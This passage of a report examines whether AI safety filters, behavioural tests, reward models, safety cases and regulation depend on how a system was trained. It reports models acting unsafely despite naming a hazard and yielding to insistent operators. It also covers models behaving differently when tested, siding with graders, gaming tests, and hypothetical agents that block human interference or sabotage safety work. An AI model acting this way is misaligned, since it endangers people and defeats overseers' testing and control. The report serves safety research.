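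The filter is mathematically guaranteed to keep the gripper from hitting the obstacle, but the two still collided in nearly a third of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things.

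Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested cloned policies on a real arm working close to people or, in one task, a printed face. The tasks included taking blocks from a moving hand. Without a filter, the policies broke the safety limits in 56% of time steps and at least once in every run. With the researchers' filter, they never broke the limits and completed the tasks about as often (80% of runs, compared with 79% without it).

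The braking filter only slows or stops the arm along the path the policy has already chosen, while a barrier-function filter pushes the arm away from people. On a block-sorting task, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with the braking filter and 43% with the barrier function. The demonstrations contained no such pushes, so the barrier function moved the arm into positions that the policy hadn't been trained on and often couldn't recover from. The braking filter avoids this, and slowing the arm didn't give the policy unfamiliar inputs because they didn't include the arm's speed.

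A filter's guarantee can therefore hold regardless of how the policy was produced, but its effect on performance still depends on the method. The rule u = −0.618x gives a sensible action from any position, so it still works wherever a filter pushes the system. The same push can cause distribution shift for a cloned policy by moving the system into states unlike those in the policy's training data.

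Some limits are hard to write as equations, so researchers also train filters. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that accepts a constraint in ordinary language. A learned critic estimates whether a proposed action would violate the constraint, and if so, a second learned policy takes over. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a learned filter that stopped a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag. Such filters can supervise any policy, but they can have the faults of the methods used to train them.

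Nobody has a barrier function that can stop a general AI system from writing a misleading email. The closest equivalents for such systems are monitors, sandboxes and restricted permissions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, which includes treating a model like an employee who might be working against the company. Most of these measures require only that the AI is a program running on a computer. They give weaker assurance than the cap in the running example because a monitor can fail to recognise harm.

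### Behavioural tests

Testers can also run the same tests on any policy, however it was trained. If a policy passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a policy that failed more often would pass them all less than 5% of the time. This limit applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use and the policy doesn't behave differently during testing.

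The first condition can fail even when the model stays the same. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six vision-language models on eleven tasks in which following an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, the robot has to clear a knife off a board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. In some versions the model said in chat what a robot should do, and in others it controlled a simulated arm. All versions included the information that revealed the hazard.

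| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models | 14% | 47% |

The other three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model pointed out the hazard and then acted anyway. The models gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. DeepSeek's model would have ranked among the safest of the six in a chat test.

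The evidence on the second condition is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested. This changed how often some models acted covertly, but had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that open models' ability to detect a test is only weakly related to whether they behave differently in one, although its detailed analysis of behaviour covers only one model.

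Training can also change what a test result means. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may come from the models recognising tests better. The late versions of o3 that sided with their grader raise the same concern. A linear controller can't recognise a test, so the same score is better evidence about the controller than about a model that might be trying to please its grader.

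### Separating the goal from the way to reach it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it. As in RLHF, people's judgements train a reward model, which supplies the rewards for RL. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. When a task is too difficult for people to judge unaided, agents trained on simpler tasks would help them. For example, one agent might summarise a novel's plot and check its grammar so that a person can judge the agent that wrote it.

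Developers can switch to a more capable agent and keep the same reward model. This approach was proposed with RL agents in mind, but other methods can use the reward model too. A planner can use it to score predicted futures, evolution can use it to score whole policies, and best-of-n sampling can use it to pick among finished answers. Behaviour cloning has no separate goal to carry over, and DPO combines the goal and the policy in one network.

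The separation is incomplete, however, because a reward model is accurate mainly for the kinds of behaviour that people have judged. Leike and colleagues show this with an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent rose while the real game score fell sharply.

The running example shows why a new optimiser can cause this. Suppose people have judged only gains between 0.3 and 0.6, and the reward model is a straight line through the true costs at those two gains, 2.14 and 1.62. An optimiser that makes small changes might move to 0.65, where the true cost is still 1.62. One that searches every gain up to 1.9 chooses 1.9, where the line predicts an impossible cost of −0.63 and the true cost is 24. Both optimisers use the same goal and reward model, but the wider search reaches gains far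 outside the range people judged.

The remedy, which resembles DAgger, is to keep collecting judgements on the behaviour the new optimiser produces and to retrain the reward model on them as training continues. A developer who changes the training method can therefore keep the procedure for collecting judgements but shouldn't assume that the old reward model is still good enough.

### What safety plans assume about training

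DeepMind's 2025 plan assumes a broad paradigm in which developers increase computation and data, use learning and search to turn them into abilities, and improve the algorithms. RL is one way to apply human judgements, and Shah and colleagues say that existing techniques such as RL may suffice. Most of the plan would still apply if DPO, cloning or planning in a learned model replaced RL. Evolution strategies are a borderline case because the plan focuses on abilities learned by gradient descent, and these strategies don't compute gradients by backpropagation. Human judgements could still guide them just as well.

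Shah and colleagues expect this paradigm to last until at least 2030. They argue that its inputs can keep growing, that it has a large lead in money and expertise, and that no mature alternative shows similar promise. The plan would be less necessary if progress stalled. If a different paradigm takes over, many parts of the plan "will no longer be appropriate".

They also describe four kinds of safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). The four kinds depend on training to different extents, so a change of training method would affect them differently.

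| Argument | Evidence | After a change of training method |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't cause severe harm | Tests of its abilities | Repeat the tests |
| People would notice and stop the harm | Attempts to get harmful actions past the monitors | Keep the safeguards and repeat the attempts |
| Training gave the system the intended goal | The training process | Make a new argument |
| Analysis shows that its outputs are safe | The inside of the finished model | Check that the analysis works on the new model |

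Older proposals show which assumptions about training have held up. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares plans from before large language models were widely used. Seven of the eleven train a model with RL, a learned reward or human approval. In two others, a person answers questions with the model's help, the model learns to imitate the answers, and the cycle repeats. In "microscope AI", people study what a predictive model has learned and make the decisions themselves. The remaining proposal trains a model only on science, engineering and mathematics problems and doesn't specify the training method.

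Hubinger called it an open question whether powerful AI would need RL. He expected imitation of human language to be competitive for general decision-making but not for fine motor control. Language models gained much of their ability from imitation, but the leading labs then returned to RL for reasoning, which makes the two imitation proposals look less competitive than they did in 2020. He was partly right about motor control. General language models still fail at delicate tasks such as inserting a plug, but policies that clone human movements have become good at many kinds of manipulation.

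Most of the proposals also rely on inspecting the network for deception, whether it learned by RL or by imitation. Five years later, Shah and colleagues wrote that interpretability research couldn't yet support such inspections. Switching between RL and imitation would not have solved this problem.

The training method matters for one kind of inspection. Several proposals try to rule out deception by verifying that the model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a person would say, rather than by its later effects. Hubinger considers this natural for imitation, but possibly much harder when training adds up rewards over a whole episode, because such training favours actions that lead to reward later.

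### Methods tied to language models

Some safety methods work with only one kind of system, and monitoring written reasoning is the clearest example. ACT and Diffusion Policy map images directly to movements, so they produce no reasoning to read. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable works only if the policy understands instructions; in Anthropic's 2025 study, this removed most of the wider misalignment. A KL penalty needs a starting model whose behaviour is worth staying close to.

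Interpretability tools may transfer better. Many of them break a network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at a time, and label each one by the inputs that activate it. This should work on any network that uses only a small part of its knowledge for each task. Some researchers suspect that networks trained on data about the same world develop similar internal representations. If so, a tool might translate the activity of an unfamiliar network into concepts already identified in language models. This remains a hypothesis, and the networks it would be used on may not exist yet.

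Researchers could also repeat many experiments on a different kind of AI. For example, they could give it coding tasks with tests that it can cheat and see whether learning to cheat affects its other behaviour. The results might differ from those for language models, and the measurements might mean something different too. For instance, a questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in language models could measure something else in a system that generalises differently.

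Safety methods are harder to apply to a system that learns while people are using it. If a future system gained most of its abilities from notes like those in the humanoid test, the results of a safety test would hold only until its notes changed, and an inspection of its weights would miss much of what it had learned. Shah and colleagues leave the risk that such learning changes a model's goals to future work, because they judged this kind of learning too weak at present.

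Safety research on language models could be useful even if none of its techniques transfer, because language models will probably help to build, test and monitor their successors. That work would be easier with trustworthy models than with misaligned ones, which could sabotage it.

### Rules about techniques, uses and planning

Legislators face a similar choice. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI partly by a list of techniques: machine learning (including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning), approaches based on logic and knowledge, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The list covered behavioural cloning, evolutionary methods and arguably the MPC controllers that refineries had used since the 1970s. EU governments wanted a clearer line between AI and simpler software. A list of techniques also needs updating whenever researchers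 invent a new one.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system by what it does. Such a system must operate with some autonomy and infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most obligations for high-risk systems depend on how the system is used, for example to screen job applicants or as a safety component in a machine. A company that replaces an RL policy with a cloned one for the same use would normally have the same obligations. It is less clear whether the definition covers calculated controllers, because solving an equation may not count as inferring.

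The Act still refers to training in its rules for general-purpose models, where it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This threshold applies equally to RL and imitation, but it works best when ability comes mainly from training computation. That is less true of some alternatives. A planner can gain ability by searching longer at run time, and GPT-6 Astra did much better on RoboDojo with reference material and extra steps, without further training. The Commission can designate models below the threshold and can amend it, but in practice somebody must first notice that the threshold is missing capable models.

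In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose rules for long-term planning agents, meaning systems designed to prefer plans they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. They worry that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind could secure its reward by preventing people from interfering, and could behave well in tests to avoid being stopped. They conclude that developers shouldn't be allowed to build such agents, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them.

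This rule targets a suspected cause of danger more directly than a list of techniques or a compute threshold does. It would cover both RL agents and capable planners that use learned world models, but not short-horizon controllers. Its weakness is that planning can be hard to detect. A program that searches through future states is easy to identify, but a language model may plan inside its network, and its developers may not know how far ahead. If tests can't determine this either, a regulator has to ask how the developer trained the system.

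### What agnosticism gives up

Rules and tests that ignore the training method are harder to evade and slower to go out of date, but they leave out useful information. Suppose that 10% of policies trained by one method have a hidden fault, compared with 1% of those trained by another, and that a test catches half of all faults. A policy that passes the test still has a 5.3% chance of a fault if it was trained by the first method, and a 0.5% chance if it was trained by the second. A regulator who ignores the training method would treat both policies the same. No such figures exist for advanced AI, because there is still too little evidence about which hazards follow from which method.

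Knowing which method produced a policy helps engineers find specific faults. They can calculate the stability margin of an LQG controller instead of waiting for it to fail. If a cloned robot arm never starts moving, the recordings may show that the operators paused before each demonstration, which a test of the finished policy wouldn't reveal. For an outcome-conditioned policy, engineers can check whether good results in the data came from luck, and for an RL policy, whether the training tasks had rewards that it could exploit.

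Rules could apply to every system with a given use or level of ability, regardless of the training technique, and still require developers to disclose each stage of training as part of the safety evidence. The disclosure should include the training of any teacher model, because a student model can copy its teacher's exploits.
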